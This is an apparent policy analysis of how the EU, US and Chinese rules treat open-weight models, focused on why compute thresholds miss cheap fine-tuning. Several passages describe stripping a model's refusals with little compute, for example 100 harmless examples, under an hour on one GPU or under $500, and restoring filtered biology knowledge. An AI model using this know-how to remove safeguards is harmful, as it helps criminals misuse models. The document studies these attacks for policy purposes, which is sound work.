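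In July 2025 the White House endorsed open models in *America's AI Action Plan*, which leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer and calls on the government to create a supportive environment for open models. In 2026, however, some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for their developers' alleged copying of American ones, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. The article also argues that a government review of AI risks should cover both open and closed models.

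Export controls suit closed weights better than open ones. A government can require a licence before a company sends closed weights abroad, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied. Khawam concludes that controls can still help if they apply at the right points in the supply chain. For very large models, the hardware needed to run them is one such point.

An article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to verify every downloader's identity, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. A second article there accepts that controls can gain time but warns against shutting down American work on open models when development has spread around the world. The case for controls is strongest when a developer has a clear lead, because even a short delay then gives defenders extra time.

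### Whether publishing weights is speech

A US law that required a licence to publish weights might also violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedents concern encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that source code was speech and that the government's licensing rules were unconstitutional, but the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

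Model weights are harder to classify than source code. Programmers write code and read one another's work, whereas a training process produces weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or explanation. But researchers publish weights to share scientific results, and other researchers study them.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film licensing in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the law did not protect the film. A similar system for weights would give regulators little time for testing like OpenAI's, unless developers had to begin the tests well before release.

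### The European Union's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models but exempts developers of open models from some of them. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model, under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely. The developer then need not prepare the technical documents that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

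The exemption does not apply to models that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, mainly on the basis of training compute. Developers of those models must test them (including against attacks), reduce serious risks, report major incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

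The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, calls for safeguards that can withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer releases the model. Refusal training alone would not meet that standard for published weights. A developer could still argue that its model is acceptably safe without refusals, but it would need the kind of worst-case evidence that OpenAI collected.

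### China's draft export controls

Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open models, so Chinese policy affects what people elsewhere can download. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. In a piece on the draft that month, CNAS described a potential shift in Beijing's approach to open weights.

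The draft is less restrictive than a ban. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), it exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

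The draft would also let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, the kind of access that the American order to Anthropic restricted in June. If the final rules discouraged new open releases, foreigners could still use the latest Chinese models online but might no longer be able to download them. Weights that Chinese companies have already published, including Kimi K3's, would remain in circulation.

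## What cheap fine-tuning implies for compute thresholds

The EU decides which models pose systemic risk mainly by whether their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, crosses a threshold. California and New York also use training compute thresholds to decide which developers have special safety duties. Removing a model's refusals takes far too little compute to cross any of these thresholds on its own, but they still matter for tampering because they determine which original developers have to plan for it.

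### Why lawmakers count operations

A law about dangerous models has to identify them before release, when testing is unfinished. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives four reasons for using compute to do this. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable; in one comparison of 231 language models, larger training runs generally achieved a lower loss. Developers can estimate the compute while they are still planning the training. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, may be able to check the figure without seeing the model. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers. An H100 running at half its top speed would need about 5.6 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, costing about $17 million at an assumed $3 an hour.

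Erben and colleagues recommend using a compute threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Regulators would then examine those models more closely to assess how dangerous they are.

### The European rules

Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", which put it in the systemic-risk category, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not started. The developer may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but it cannot use the model's safeguards as grounds for exemption from the category. This restriction makes sense for open-weight models, because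 other people can remove their safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

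The 10²⁵ figure reflects the models of 2023, and several governments want a higher one. France and Germany had pushed for this to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). The Commission can change the figure without new legislation. It included a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but in April it had still not committed to an update. By then observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

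The EU amended the Act in May 2026, mainly to deal with problems such as missing technical standards. The summary in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, mentions no change to the threshold, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it separately since.

A different rule applies to someone who modifies another developer's model. The Commission treats that person as the provider of a new model, with their own duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the person doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of a standard threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model is in the systemic-risk category and 3.3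 × 10²² otherwise.

### The American rules

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law aims to prevent catastrophes, such as a model contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries or to $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue below $500 million have lighter duties.

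New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. After amendments this year, it has the same 10²⁶ threshold and revenue test as California's law. An earlier version also covered distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version leaves them out. The European guidelines leave a similar gap, since a developer who distills a model need not count the compute that went into the larger one.

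Both American laws count the compute used in later fine-tuning toward the original training total. Read literally, they could treat anyone who fine-tunes a model already above 10²⁶ operations as having trained a frontier model, however little compute they add. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, but it is unclear whether this exclusion covers someone who changes the weights.

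The question is probably still theoretical for open-weight models. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so its developer would have needed to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The models in the European Commission's worked examples were trained on at most 36 trillion tokens.

### How far fine-tuning falls below a third

For conventional models, the Commission accepts the formula already used here for fine-tuning, six operations per parameter per training token. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the figures for Llama 3 70B, therefore took

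6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A model trained with about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, so the Act does not presume that it poses systemic risk. A third of its training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A company that fine-tunes all the weights on one million tokens of customer letters uses 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The threshold, a third of the original compute, is five million times higher. The number of parameters cancels out, so the comparison depends only on the amount of text. The company would have to train on five trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

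Zeroth-order methods use more arithmetic but also stay far below the threshold. A MeZO run of 20,000 steps, as in the 2023 experiments, makes 640,000 forward passes on single examples. At 500 tokens per example and two operations per parameter per token, that takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. An evolution-strategies run that processes 1.5 billion tokens, the earlier estimate for the Countdown experiments, takes 2.1 × 10²⁰.

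| Training applied to the 70-billion-parameter model | Operations | Times smaller than a third of the original compute | Times smaller than the lowest fallback, 3.3 × 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation on one million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 5,000,000 | 79,000 |
| MeZO, 20,000 steps | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 47,000 | 740 |
| Evolution strategies, 1.5 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 10,000 | 160 |

These figures hold even if forward passes are counted in full. The Commission counts any computation that directly contributes to changing the weights, which should include the forward passes of a zeroth-order method.

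The result is similar for Volkov's 45-minute run on Llama 3 70B. The run used an A100, which the Commission's guidelines list with a top speed of about 300 trillion operations per second, so it took at most 8.1 × 10¹⁷ operations. At half its top speed, the same chip would need about 440 years to reach a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Teaching a model dangerous knowledge takes more training than removing its safeguards, but it can also stay below the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on 300 million tokens when they tried to restore the biology they had filtered out of its training data. The threshold, a third of the original training, would have been about 183 billion tokens, roughly 600 times as many.

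Only the adversary OpenAI simulated for gpt-oss-120b comes close to the line. The low end of its budget was about a sixth of the cost of the original training, so an attacker with that much money could run large-scale reinforcement learning without crossing the line. Gpt-oss-120b itself probably falls below the 10²⁵ threshold. Its training took 2.1 million GPU-hours, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations if the H100s ran at half their top speed, excluding the compute used to generate any private synthetic data.

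### Who the one-third rule is for

In its *General FAQ*, the Commission presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. It did not design the rule to detect tampering. In the guidelines, it acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

The Commission's reasoning also implies a division of responsibility. The Commission holds that the original developer of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the risk, so the modifier has to assess it. By implication, the original developer can foresee smaller modifications and should take them into account. Removing refusals is easily foreseeable. Read this way, the rule leaves tampering that needs little compute to the developer who published the weights,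 which fits the code of practice's call for safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks.

This allocation works only if the original model is in the systemic-risk category. The developer of a smaller open-weight model does not have to assess systemic risk, and a person who removes the model's refusals stays below the one-third compute threshold, so neither has a duty under these rules to consider what the altered model could do. The Commission could argue that removing safeguards significantly changes the systemic risk even without much compute, since it calls the one-third figure "indicative". But it describes the threshold as the test in its FAQ, and a small developer would reasonably rely on that.

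Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. A harmful fine-tuning run on one million tokens takes as much arithmetic as a harmless run on the same amount of text, so any threshold low enough to cover the harmful run would also cover the harmless one. The company with its customer letters would have to file documents, while someone who had altered a model to commit fraud would be unlikely to notify a regulator.

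The amount of fine-tuning is also a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, know of no technique for using the amount of fine-tuning to calculate an upper limit on the change, and doubt that one will appear soon. The experiments on refusals support this view. Guo and colleagues found that 100 harmless examples removed most refusals, and that another 4,900 did not raise harmful compliance further.

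### Whether compute picks out the right developers

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the best-known defence of thresholds, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is the most suitable first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny. Their argument does not depend on detecting altered models. They accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk and say that regulators should also use model tests and risk assessments to decide which safety measures a model needs.

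Compute is clearly a better basis for thresholds than parameter count, because a parameter limit can treat similarly capable models very differently. Llama 3 8B matches the original 65-billion-parameter Llama on MMLU with about an eighth of the parameters. It trained on about ten times as much text, so its training compute was slightly higher, at 7.2 × 10²³ operations compared with 5.5 × 10²³.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the opposing case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number in a law will soon be wrong. The essay cites Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that did worse than Llama 3 8B even though, by the formula above, it took about five times as much training compute. Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it reason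 for longer or use tools, without adding to its training compute. Hooker recommends thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and a risk index that combines several measures.

Erben and colleagues, including Heim, later conceded part of this. They write that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened as developers rely more on synthetic data, reinforcement learning and reasoning during use. DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute after pretraining, which Erben and colleagues say they would not have predicted a year earlier. They still consider compute the best measure available before a model exists, and want regulators to review the threshold twice a year.

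They also point out reasons both to lower and to raise the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which would justify a lower threshold. But regulators can examine only a limited number of models, and society may learn to cope with capabilities that were once dangerous, which would justify a higher one. They recommend raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ because the present one would cover too many older models.

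*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls many criticisms of compute thresholds reasonable but defends the thresholds as an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. It recommends changes to make the thresholds harder to avoid. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that a threshold based on a single measure abandons the technology-neutral approach on which the EU originally based the AI Act.

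Low-compute fine-tuning strengthens Hooker's argument about risk more than the argument about capability. It can make a model far more willing to help a criminal while adding almost nothing to its training compute. But it usually doesn't make the model much more capable, so the original training compute still predicts its abilities about as well. Heim and Koessler's filter can therefore still find the models whose altered versions would be most dangerous, though it works less well for capable models trained with little compute. In SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

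### What compute providers could check

A threshold also depends on developers reporting their compute honestly. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could help verify these reports, because they hold data on the size of their customers' jobs. Governments could also require cloud companies to identify customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power, much as banks identify customers under anti-money-laundering rules. A regulator could keep a register of who owns clusters outside the cloud. It would also have reason to investigate a developer that declared little compute for an unusually capable model.

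These checks suit pretraining, which uses thousands of GPUs for weeks, but a regulator would learn little about tampering from them. Removing refusals can take less than an hour on one rented GPU, about as much compute as a student project, and some people can do it on their own machine. To a compute provider, forward-only training also looks more like ordinary model use than training with backpropagation does.

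To find such small jobs, a provider would have to examine what its customers compute, not just how much, which would expose the data of many legitimate businesses. Erben and colleagues think it is unclear whether the AI Act authorizes even the larger checks, and they expect cloud companies to resist anything that might compromise client confidentiality.

### Other triggers for legal duties

Some lawmakers have turned to company size. New York's original bill defined large developers by compute, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue test instead. Revenue is easy to verify and shows which companies can afford extensive safety work. However, a small company can publish the weights of a dangerous model, and an individual who alters one may have no revenue from it.

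In late 2026 the leading companies discussed limits based on a property of the model itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is

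perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.25 would have an average loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. At a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2.

Because perplexity measures a result of training rather than the compute used, it reflects improvements in algorithms and data that a compute threshold misses. But developers can only forecast it until they have trained the model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. Kaplan also expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

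A perplexity limit would be no better than a compute threshold at detecting tampering, because a model can stop refusing harmful requests with little change in its perplexity on ordinary text.

Behavioural tests could detect the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose giving the original and altered models the same questions and comparing their abilities or their individual answers. If the questions included harmful requests, the loss of refusals would be obvious. The proposal leaves policymakers to decide how different the altered version must be to count as a new model in law. There would also be many models to test, since 10a Labs counted thousands of altered models from more than a thousand producers. Sites that host weights are better placed to run the tests than a regulator, but they would see only the models that people upload.

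Lawmakers could instead base duties on what a model can do after worst-case fine-tuning, which OpenAI tested for gpt-oss. The original developer would run the test before publishing the weights, so regulators would not need to find everyone who alters the model. The test is too expensive to require for every small model, so a law would still need an easy way to choose which developers must run it. The law could use a compute threshold and let regulators add capable models that fall below it.

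The level of the threshold therefore matters a lot for open weights. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token and would cross 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion training tokens, so it is probably in the EU's systemic-risk category now. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would probably remove it from that category. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion parameters per token and would have needed about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵, yet removing its refusals cost less than $500. The Commission would have to designate such models individually to make their developers responsible for what altered versions can do.
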